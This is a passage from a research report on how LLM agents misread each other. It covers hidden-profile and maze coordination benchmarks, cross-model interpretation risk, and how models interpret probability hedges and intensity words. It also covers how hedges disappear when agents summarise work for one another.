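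None of these runs used the strongest models of late 2026. A November experiment on a different kind of task, reported in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), did include GPT-6 Astra. Pairs of agents with a shared store coordinated through it in 50 of 50 valid trials with GPT-6 Astra, in 26 of 49 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and in none with a Google model from the more expensive "Pro" tier. The models differed mainly in whether their agents wrote anything to the store, and much less in whether they used what was there, whereas the agents in CooperBench wrote a lot.

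*MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, found that most models did better with a partner on tasks that one agent could do alone, and that weaker models gained most. *TeamBench* (2026) found that using a team improves results on tasks where single agents struggle but worsens them where single agents already do well. The size of any gap between single agents and teams would therefore depend heavily on which tasks a benchmark contains.

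### A misread coordinate

Misreadings are easier to see in a maze than in coding tasks, which leave it unclear whether an agent misread a message or disregarded it. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model maps of the same six-by-six maze, each with about half the cells hidden. The agents could talk in any format but had to agree on every move. As a baseline, a single agent received both partial maps, so it had the same scattered information but didn't have to discuss it. Nearly all of the 32 models did reliably worse in pairs than alone, including many that solved the mazes almost perfectly by themselves.

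In one exchange between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, while the second used (column, row). The start (1,1) and goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents' maps seemed to match. The second agent then reported a wall at (1,2), meaning the cell below the start. The first read this as the cell to the right, which its own map showed as open. It noticed the contradiction, apologised and accepted its partner's version, and the two agreed to move down, where the wall was.

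This is a misunderstanding in the strict sense, and it arose between two copies of one model, so shared vocabulary and identical training didn't prevent it. The first agent could have caught it by asking why a cell it saw as open was a wall, but it treated the contradiction as its own mistake.

### Hidden profiles

In CooperBench and the mazes, agents know that their partner has different information. Psychologists use a harder design, the hidden profile, to study how groups of people pool what they know. Members of the group don't know that their information differs. Everyone receives some shared facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and these point to the right answer only when combined.

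*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* applies this design to language models in a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, that both towns are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a large fire is blocking the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which has a driveway as well as the trails. Each private fact seems minor by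 itself, and no agent alone can rule out either town.

The benchmark has 65 tasks in which agents must pool facts by talking. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept only those that agents usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved before discussion with only some of them. Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups that had to pool the facts did so 30.1% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% in groups and about 98% with all the facts. GPT-5 variants did no better in groups than some smaller models, so general ability was a poor predictor of group performance.

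These are the newest results in this report for the whole benchmark, and they cover models from 2025. The 30.1% figure is also not a measure of how often ordinary teams fail, because the designers built every task so that the shared facts are misleading.

People also find hidden profiles hard. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time discussing facts everyone knew than facts only one member had. On three of the HiddenBench tasks, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, while the model scored 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap for people and under a third for the model.

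In a further test on 18 tasks, each agent had to disclose everything it knew in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The starting scores are far below the same models' scores on larger sets of tasks, so the size of the gain is less certain than the final accuracy. Still, the agents could clearly combine the facts once they had received them. In Chu and Shen's terms, these groups had failed at selection, the step in which a sender chooses and sends what matters.

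In CooperBench, by contrast, agents most often failed because one didn't act on what its partner had clearly told it. The tasks probably explain the difference. Four short facts are easy to combine once they have all been shared, but a coding agent has to keep track of its partner's plan through dozens of steps of its own work.

Neither more rounds nor more agents solved the problem. GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20, and the benefit of discussion shrank from 35 percentage points with three agents to less than one with seven. A fixed routine worked better, bringing GPT-4.1 to 80.0% on the 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong, and then it summed up the evidence before voting.

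### Testing whether agents model their partners

The HiddenBench paper attributes the failures to agents not reasoning about what others might know. Cemri and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the failures in MAST. The HiddenBench experiments with instructions only partly support this explanation. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7% on the three tasks, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Agents told that their information might differ still left out important facts.

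Ishfaq and Melo built ToMAS, a small benchmark from September 2026, to test the explanation on failures from real runs. They turned the 39 MAST failures that met their conditions into questions. The model reads the conversation up to the mistake and must state what the other agent knew or needed, or what the acting agent should have done. In one case, a coder agent wrote a time such as 09:30 in a scheduling field that accepts only an hour from 0 to 23, and a tester agent ran the schedule without checking the format. The expected answer is that the tester should have checked first. A model could fail this question because it doesn't know the scheduling format, which has little to do with understanding a partner.

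Ishfaq and Melo then trained a very small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on the questions. They compared it with an untrained copy and a copy trained on questions from an existing coordination benchmark. All three passed the same 2 of 28 test questions. The researchers found that they had set the learning rate so low that training left the model practically unchanged. They also graded each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer, so a correct reply in different words could fail. They say the experiment can't show whether such training works.

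ToMAS therefore doesn't establish whether poor modelling of partners causes the failures. Testing this would require checking whether models that answer questions about their partners well also fail less often in teams. Earlier work cited by Ishfaq and Melo suggests that this can't be assumed, because leading models could report what a partner believed but still scored 0% on hard tasks that required them to act on that belief.

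## Experiments that send the same message to different models

The two Grok agents that confused rows with columns were copies of one model. Agents built on different models might differ more in how they interpret a message. Researchers can test this directly by sending several models the same message and comparing their interpretations. Yang and colleagues did this in September 2026 with 6,629 questions and five models.

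### Measuring what a receiver understood

The study concerns interpretation risk, the probability that a receiver infers a different task from the one the sender intended. The inferred task can't be observed directly, so the researchers used a multiple-choice test as a proxy. In a separate call, the receiver sees the message and picks the description that matches it from three options: the intended task, a similar but wrong task, and "none of these". If the message asks who designed a building, the intended task is to name the person, and the wrong one might be to give the answer's category. Choosing anything except the intended task counts as an error. The researchers gave each model this test six times per question, varying the wording and order of the options.

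The factual questions came from six public collections, and all used the same template. The table shows how often each model chose wrongly.

| Model | All tests | Intended task listed first or second | Intended task listed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.7% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.3% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.2% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
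| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 10.7% | 3.8% | 24.5% |

In each collection, the worst model made 4 to 13 times as many errors as the best. Nemotron was always the worst. Qwen was the best in four collections, gpt-oss in one and Mistral in one, although Mistral was the second worst overall.

Much of this gap comes from the multiple-choice format. Nemotron tends to avoid the last option, so it often missed the intended task when that came last. Without the multiple-choice tests, the largest gap is 3.8-fold, between Mistral at 5.50% and Qwen at 1.45%. The ranking also becomes more stable, with Qwen best on all six collections and either Mistral or Nemotron worst. The models still differ, but the evidence that each has its own strengths and weaknesses as a reader is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

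### From choosing a description to doing the task

A model that picks the wrong description may still do the right task. Yang and colleagues had a judge model check 6,632 answers from four of the receivers without seeing the test results. It found that 63 answers, just under 1%, followed the wrong task. In a larger set that included answers to rewritten messages, the average error on the multiple-choice test was 12.7% where the answer followed the wrong task and 3.4% where it followed the intended one, so the test does detect some real misunderstanding.

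The multiple-choice results predict models' behaviour poorly. In a stricter check, models had to select an operation on a table, such as returning a row's identifier or its kind. Assuming that every model would always do the intended task gave better predictions than the multiple-choice results. The error rates listed in the table probably exaggerate how often a model does the wrong thing.

Misreading also accounted for few of the models' errors. They answered 59.5% of the questions incorrectly, but in about 95% of those cases they had identified the task correctly in the separate test. Most of these failures probably occurred because the models lacked the knowledge to answer.

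### When it helps to know the receiver

If models read differently, a sender might want to know which one it is writing to. Yang and colleagues prove that this knowledge helps only if the best message differs between receivers:

value of knowing the receiver = min_j E[J_j(R)] − E[min_j J_j(R)]

Here J_j(R) is the expected loss from sending message j to receiver R, and E is the average over possible receivers. The first term is the lowest loss a sender can achieve by sending every receiver the same message. The second is the loss when each receiver gets the message that is best for it. The difference is never negative, and is zero when one message is best for every receiver.

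Suppose the planner in the software-release example is equally likely to be writing to agent A or agent B, and has each agent's misreading rate for four possible wordings. The numbers are invented.

| Wording | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remove" | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| "Switch off but do not delete" | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| "Archive" | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| "Disable" | 6% | 4% | 5% |

If the planner chooses between "remove" and "switch off but do not delete", the longer wording is better for both agents. Knowing which agent will read the message therefore wouldn't change what the planner sends, even though agent A misreads either wording three times as often as agent B. If the choice is between "archive" and "disable", both words have the same average error, 5%, when the planner doesn't know the receiver. If it does know, it can lower the average error to 3% by sending "archive"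 to A and "disable" to B.

A large difference in error rates, like the one between Mistral and Qwen, is therefore not enough to show that a sender should adapt its messages to each model. The models could all need the same improvement to the messages, some more than others.

### One added line that helped every model

Yang and colleagues found much the same when they tried to reduce errors by rewriting the messages. They first estimated how eight features of a message's form, such as a long question or no stated answer type, affected errors in each receiver. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then wrote four new versions of each message that avoided the riskiest features. A separate model call rejected versions that changed the task. The system sent the remaining version with the lowest predicted risk, or kept the original if the predicted gain was too small.

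On 1,579 questions that the researchers had not used to develop the method, the error rate fell from 4.16% to 2.31%. When they only asked DeepSeek to make the questions clearer and sent its first acceptable version, the rate was 3.85%. In 97% of the messages that the full method changed, the rewriter kept the question and added a line stating the required output, such as "Give the name of the person asked for." Most of the rewrites that were only meant to be clearer still didn't state the output. An unstated output was the riskiest feature for all five models, but it raised Nemotron's error rate by about 5 percentage points and Qwen's by less than 1.

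The system also estimated which model was the receiver, based on five earlier answers. Replacing this estimate with equal odds for all five models changed only 2 of 7,895 choices. This is weak evidence that knowing the receiver makes little difference, because the estimate was right only 25% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A better comparison is a version that was given the exact identity of each receiver, which had an error rate of 2.30%, practically the same as the 2.31% without that information.

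The researchers later tested a fixed rule that keeps every question and adds a line stating the output, whichever model reads it. Across Gemma, gpt-oss and Mistral, the rule cut errors from 3.45% to 2.47%, while choosing among guided rewrites by predicted risk cut them to 2.61%. When the researchers added Nemotron and used a smaller set of questions, the guided rewrites had a slightly lower error rate than the fixed rule (3.01% against 3.21%) because they helped Nemotron considerably more.

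In this setting, rewriting reduced risk mostly by fixing underspecification that hurt every reader, and only a little by removing private dialects. Attempts to predict errors support this, since a predictor trained without information about the receiver ranked messages by risk for a given model nearly as well as one trained with it. The models differed mainly in how often they made errors, and less in which messages caused them.

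However, more than half of the average improvement came from Nemotron, and some of that may reflect its difficulty with the last option. Rewriting also reduced the share of wrong final answers only slightly, from 59.3% to 58.3%.

One set of errors looked more like the result of a difference in dialect. An early version of the rewriter copied words such as "kind" and "attribute" from the task descriptions into some messages. gpt-oss interpreted them literally and chose the wrong task more often. On questions that asked for a value, its error rate was 2.65 points higher than with the original messages. The increase disappeared after the researchers instructed the rewriter to avoid such words.

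### Asking questions to identify the receiver

In another experiment, the sender could first ask the receiver a test question and use the result to update its estimate of which model the receiver was. The system then chose among ordinary rewrites of the message. Without a test question, the error rate was 3.84%, and perfect knowledge of the receiver would have lowered it only to 3.77%.

| When the sender asked a test question | Receiver correctly identified | Error rate |
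|---|---|---|
| Never | 25% | 3.84% |
| Only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost | 28% | 3.79% |
| Always, choosing the most revealing question | 44% | 3.80% |

Always asking greatly improved identification without improving communication, as expected from the theorem. For half of the questions, the system rated the same version of the message best for all five models, so asking could not have changed its choice. On another 2,400 questions, the benefit of selective asking was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of correct answers fell slightly.

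These test questions were about the receiver, not the message, so the small benefit is not evidence against asking clarifying questions, such as whether "remove" means delete or switch off.

### Longer instructions and stronger models

Yang and colleagues tested five models, none of them a leading one, on one-sentence factual questions. They supplied a single wrong reading for each question. The questions had none of the exceptions and approval limits that agents' instructions often contain. The eight features concerned form rather than meaning, so the rewriting experiment was unlikely to detect whether two models understood a term like "high-risk" differently. Separate tests are needed to compare how models interpret single vague words.

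Disagreement is much more common when models apply general rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic used to train Claude. Each model saw the same real conversations and judged whether the responses complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of these, including a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement in more than 85% of conversations.

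Five judges are likely to disagree sometimes even if each is fairly reliable. If each model independently departed from a common reading 15% of the time, the five would disagree in about 56% of cases. But He and colleagues also found systematic differences. All five models tended to read rules broadly, some more strongly than others, and the tendency varied from rule to rule. On the five most disputed rules, telling every model to use the same method of interpretation generally reduced disagreement. Some of the divergence therefore arose because the rules didn't specify a method.

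Leading models of 2025 disagreed too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's complete model specification, a long document on how the company's models should behave, and had them judge whether the same responses complied with it. Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two judges, was 0.42. Among the scenarios where the five OpenAI models tested differed most, all five failed to comply in 9.7% by majority vote of the judges, and in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

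Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the specification's principles and wording. However, they designed the scenarios to bring values into conflict and chose many of them because models responded to them differently, so ordinary instructions should cause less disagreement. Two judges can also read a rule the same way and still differ about whether a response breaks it.

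Other experiments use skills, written procedures that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 skills on four models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 5. The models' average adherence to the applicable requirements ranged from 26% to 54%. In *SkVM* (2026), a study of eight models, skills worsened results on 7% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25% for Qwen3-30B. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of three models and three kinds of agent software. On 37% of 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

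These large differences reflect both how models interpret a message and how they act on it. One procedure in *SIGIL* requires an agent to check for a signed agreement before it sends patient data to another company. A model can fully understand this requirement and still skip the check. Cheng and colleagues also found that some agents struggled to carry out or adapt a recommended procedure, which made the procedure a burden.

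### How models fill the gaps

When a message is underspecified, each model fills the gaps in its own way. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 60 requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. They left some requirements out of each prompt and checked whether models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This was more common for format requirements (70.7%) than for conditional requirements (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather.

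When one version of a model replaced another, large drops in compliance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt did not ask for it. A message can therefore work for months because the receiver happens to supply what the sender left out, then fail when someone replaces the model. Stating every requirement does not fully solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as Yang, Shi and colleagues added more requirements to a prompt.

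In a more extreme example, *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts to the minimum that one model needed and then gave them to five others. The short prompts usually still worked, but one made for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five, apparently because Qwen had filled in something missing from the prompt that the other models did not.

The best message probably depends on the receiver sometimes. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for individual models on chess puzzles and tried them on other models. Average accuracy rose in 31 of 49 combinations and fell in 16. One model's prompt helped all seven of the others, but the prompt that brought its own model the largest gain made five of the other seven worse. Those five models may have understood the advice but been unable to use it.

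## How language models read vague and hedged words

The planner in the software-release example told the data agent to remove the old accounts if that was "likely to be safe". The data agent still has to decide what probability of safety is high enough to go ahead. People have the same trouble with such words. In 1951, US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He later proposed giving each such word a fixed numerical range.

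In 1990, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 studies of how people translate probability words into numbers. They found broad agreement on most of 52 expressions, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026). The exception was "possible", which some people put near 50% and others near zero, probably because they took it to mean only "not impossible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, gives a range of 17% to 89% for the same word. The topic matters too, since people take "possible" to mean a higher chance when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if both are equally common.

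### From a word to a number

Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked each model ten times per expression to rate the probability of an event described that way from 0 to 100. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and nearly all of them agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Earlier studies of GPT-4 had similar results. In *Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (2023), GPT-4's estimates for 23 phrases differed from people's about as much as people's differed from each other, and in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain" and "about even".

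Models and people differed most on "possible", which the models rated about 51 on average and people about 37. The models also disagreed with each other most on this word. The human average is misleading because people's answers fall into two groups on either side of it, and a model that answers 50 agrees with only one of them.

Models tended to read all the expressions except the three fixed points as more probable than people do. The shift seemed about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but that difference could be due to chance. Models also treated opposites more symmetrically than people do. People's average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96.

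Petridis and colleagues conclude that people will underestimate the risk when a model describes side effects as "unlikely", because the model uses the word for a higher probability than they do. This conclusion assumes that a model gives a word the same probability when writing it as when reading it, which is not true of every model they tested.

When the researchers also asked for a short explanation, most models' answers became more consistent across attempts but differed more from one another. An agent that reasons about a hedge before acting may therefore interpret it more consistently without getting any closer to what the sender meant. Several of the stronger models became less consistent on "possible", perhaps because explaining the word brought out both of its meanings.

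Explaining caused new errors in two small models. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and once gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%, because it had estimated how often the text quoted in the question would occur in ordinary writing. Such errors may be rarer when the hedge is part of a normal sentence. The study tested words on their own, with one wording of the instructions and only ten answers per word, so small differences between models mean little.

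### From a number to a word and back

When agents express probabilities in words, the sender turns an estimate into a word or phrase and the receiver turns it back into an estimate. Petridis and colleagues tested both steps, using the same model as sender and receiver. They gave the model a random number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave it the phrase and asked for a number. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials for each model.

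A model that ignores the phrase and always answers 50 has an average error of 25, because numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 100 are on average 25 away from the middle. Any useful exchange has to do better than that. Some error is unavoidable if a model uses only a few values. If it uses k values, the best it can do is divide the scale into k equal bands and answer with the midpoint of each. The average distance to a midpoint is a quarter of a band's width, so the smallest possible error is

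(100 / k) / 4 = 25 / k

GPT-5.4 gave only nine different numbers, which makes its minimum error 2.8. Its actual error was 5.0, so less than half of the error came from inconsistent use of words.

| Model | Round-trip error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
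| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Four of the 19 models, the last three in the table and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, did worse than always answering 50. When the researchers shuffled Mistral's answers among the starting numbers, the error was often about as low as with the real pairing, so its phrases may have carried no information. Gemma 4 8B was inconsistent, using about three different phrases when given the same number five times, whereas GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same one.

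Within model families, smaller models generally did worse. When a strong orchestrator delegates to cheaper subagents, it may therefore use hedges consistently while the subagents may not. But a low error shows only that a model reads hedges the same way it writes them. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 80% and read it back as 80% would have a perfect score, but other readers would misunderstand it.

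### A hedge and a threshold

Small differences in interpretation matter most when an agent has to act once a risk reaches a set threshold. Suppose the planner estimates a 30% chance that another system still needs the old accounts, and the data agent has instructions to ask before removing anything if that chance is 40% or more. If the planner writes "30%", the data agent removes the accounts without asking.

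Suppose the planner instead writes "it is possible that another system needs them". The data agent still goes ahead if it takes "possible" to mean 37%, the human average, but stops and asks if it takes it to mean 51%, the models' average. The higher reading leads to a harmless question only because the sentence is about a danger. If the planner had written "it is possible that removal is safe", and the rule were to proceed when safety is more likely than not, the data agent would stop at 37% and delete the accounts at 51%.

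The round-trip errors show how much the choice of model could matter. The next table shows what would happen if the same model were at both ends and the number came back too high or too low by exactly that model's average error.

| Model | 30% comes back as | Does the data agent ask at 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% or 34.5% | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% or 39% | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% or 45% | Depends on the direction of the error |
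| Llama 3 8B | 2% or 58% | Depends on the direction of the error |

These examples are only illustrations, because the averages cover the whole scale and the error at 30% could be larger or smaller. They also don't cover pairs of different models, because Petridis and colleagues did not have one model read another's phrases. Two models that are each consistent could still use "unlikely" for different numbers. The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of direct tests of agents acting on each other's hedges.

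### Words that set the size of a change

Agents also use vague words to say how much they want. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested ten such words on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model could set the share of time a team of architects spent on three tasks, and received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation". Only the word and, in some versions, the current share changed between runs. Tabach ran 6,620 trials, half of them at a setting that keeps the model's output nearly constant.

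When the instruction did not mention the current share, the ten words led to only five different typical results at that setting:

| Word | Typical share of time set |
|---|---|
| moderately | 45% |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The other three words led to values between these last two groups. Choosing "marginally" over "somewhat" would have made no difference, and "moderately" had less effect than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have read "moderately" as a call for restraint. The study didn't test a request without an intensity word, so 50% might be what this model chooses whenever someone asks for more.

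Stating the current share changed the results a great deal. From a starting share of 0% or 5%, strong words produced shares about 40 points higher than weak ones. From 75%, all ten words typically led to 80%. Much of this is sensible, because a share near the top has less room to increase, and a person would probably adjust for that too. But a sender who doesn't know the current share can't predict how large a change "significantly" will produce.

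When the share started at 89%, the model sometimes left it unchanged. It declined in all 30 runs with "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", usually explaining that the shares had to add up to 100%, and in 29 of 30 with "dramatically". With "drastically", it raised the share in 28 of 30 runs, typically to about 91%. Few people would expect "dramatically" and "drastically" to have opposite effects. An agent that declines and explains why at least gives the sender a chance to correct the request, unlike one that turns "slightly more" into 50%.

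When Tabach asked for exact numbers instead, the model set them correctly every time. Tabach tested only one small model on one kind of task, and only with increases. The study didn't compare the model with people, who might blur "slightly" and "somewhat" just as much.

There is less evidence on words for quantity. In *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025), 203 people rated how well statements such as "There are many birds in the image" fitted 1,089 photographs containing 2 to 100 objects. As the number of objects rose, people rated "many" and "a lot of" higher and "few" and "a few" lower. Of five open models that can process images, two followed this pattern to some extent, and their ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.2 to 0.5. Two others did not distinguish between the words. Even for the better models, the resemblance disappeared when they were asked for a description of the image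 instead of the amount. Poor counting could explain some of this, so the results are weak evidence about how a model would read "many errors" in a text message. None of these studies tested words for time, such as "soon".

### Whether the sender's hedge means anything

Reading a hedge correctly helps only if the sender chose it for a reason. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates, as if from a forecasting program, and had them choose one of seven phrases to describe how likely the event was. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for a given probability, and its choices were on average 8 percentage points from the values experts attach to those phrases. Most of the other models, which were mainly small, were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to choose phrases that were too strong.

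If the same models also read hedges as more probable than people do, the two errors would add up. A sender would describe a modest chance as "likely", and the receiver would read "likely" as a higher probability than a person would. The two studies used different phrases and mostly different models, so this is a guess, and it probably doesn't apply to GPT-5.4 as a sender.

The models also had to say how firm each estimate was, on a scale from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". Firmness is separate from likelihood, since a 30% estimate could rest on 50 cases or on 950. All nine models, including GPT-5.4, did poorly and mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the data. An agent could not use such phrases to decide whether to gather more evidence. The test may be too strict, though, because even 50 cases give a fairly precise estimate, and a person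 might reasonably describe all the estimates as "somewhat certain". Giving the models summary figures instead of raw estimates did not help, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing the words.

Those tests used probabilities from outside the model, but an agent more often hedges because it is unsure of its own answer. For this case, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, give "very likely" a value of 0.355 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.853 for people. To get the GPT-4o figure, the researchers had the model answer science questions using hedges, then calculated, for each hedge, the value that best predicted whether the answer was correct. A low value therefore means that answers with that hedge were less reliable than others, not that the model reads the phrase as a low probability.

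The scores run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so they have probably been rescaled. "Likely" scored 0, which taken literally would mean that every answer containing it was wrong. The order of the scores is more informative than their exact values. "I think" scored 0.71, about twice as high as "very likely", whereas people take "very likely" to be much stronger. If a receiver interpreted GPT-4o's hedges as a person would, it could therefore trust the wrong answers.

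A receiver could in principle learn a sender's private scale, meaning how much confidence each hedge expresses when that sender uses it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether they have such a scale. To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each hedge the model used.

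Within one set of questions, the averages were fairly stable. For GPT-5, a hedge's average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences to within about 11 percentage points. When the researchers applied averages from one set to another, the error rose to 26 points. So a receiver that learned what a sender's "probably" means in medical questions would know much less about what it means in history questions.

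Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across subjects. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between sets of questions was 0.88, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, whether a hedge is present is more informative than which hedge it is.

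Even that signal is weak if a model rarely hedges. Ulmer and colleagues cite a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It gave wrong answers 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

If agents stated percentages instead of hedges, the receiver would know exactly what the sender claimed, and the planner's 30% would stay below the threshold, but the percentages may be no better founded. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several ways of measuring the confidence of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used human ratings to convert the models' hedges to numbers. On multiple-choice questions, those numbers matched the models' accuracy better than the percentages the models stated. The stated percentages also tended to be multiples of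 five.

Almost all the other work is in English. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers of seven languages rate hedged answers written by GPT-5 mini. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least certain phrases than English, French and German speakers did, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. The phrases were not exact translations, so some of the difference may come from the wording. The results are still a reason for caution when a hedge is translated between agents working in different languages.

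### When the receiver has its own opinion

A receiver often knows something about the subject of a message, which can affect how it reads the sender's hedge. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought rain was, whatever they themselves believed.

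When readers had no way of knowing whether a statement was true, seven of the ten models agreed with the typical human answer more closely than the average person did. Another test used statements that readers could judge for themselves, such as true and false claims about geography. The speaker's hedge meant the same in both cases, so the answers should not have depended on whether the claim was true. But the six best models gave answers that were on average 7 points lower for false statements. For "possible", the difference was about 50 points. People's answers shifted much less.

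The difference appeared again in 400 further statements based on school science questions, for every model except the smallest. It also affected what ChatGPT wrote when given two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought a conclusion "probable". Its headline was "Scientists Conclude" for the claim that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and "Study Suggests Possible Link" for the claim that early vaccination increases the chance of autism.

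The models that Belem and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now several generations old, and later studies have mostly examined other parts of the problem. Petridis and colleagues removed the speaker and the statement to isolate the meaning of the words, so their results do not show whether newer models still mix their own beliefs with the speaker's.

An agent can reasonably doubt a colleague's claim when it has evidence of its own, but it misleads others if it reports that doubt as the colleague's. Suppose the planner writes that it is "possible" a payment partner needs the accounts. The data agent has just searched the database and found no sign of such a partner, so it tells a third agent that the planner considers the risk remote. The third agent then does not learn the planner's actual estimate. If the data agent also reports its search, the third agent will count the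 same evidence twice, first in the altered hedge and then in the search result. Hedges can also disappear altogether when one agent summarises another's work.

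## What gets lost or changed when one agent hands work to the next

Agents often pass on a summary instead of the original text. The summary may drop a hedge, weaken a requirement or leave out an observation that would have made sense later.

### How doubt disappears

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested what survives repeated retelling by passing a 195-word news article through chains of 100 calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. The article described a city's plan to renovate three libraries, and the researchers tracked 26 details. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) survived all 100 steps, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but hedges, such as an opponent's argument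 that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step.

The instruction to share the important parts encouraged some of this loss, and few real workflows involve 100 retellings of a text. The rapid loss of hedges matters more in practice, because one or two handoffs can be enough to remove them.

In a second experiment, speculative claims became firmer and overconfident ones became weaker. The experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from speculative to absolutely certain. On a 10-point scale of assertiveness, they started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so a reader of the final text could hardly tell whether the original author had been guessing or sure.

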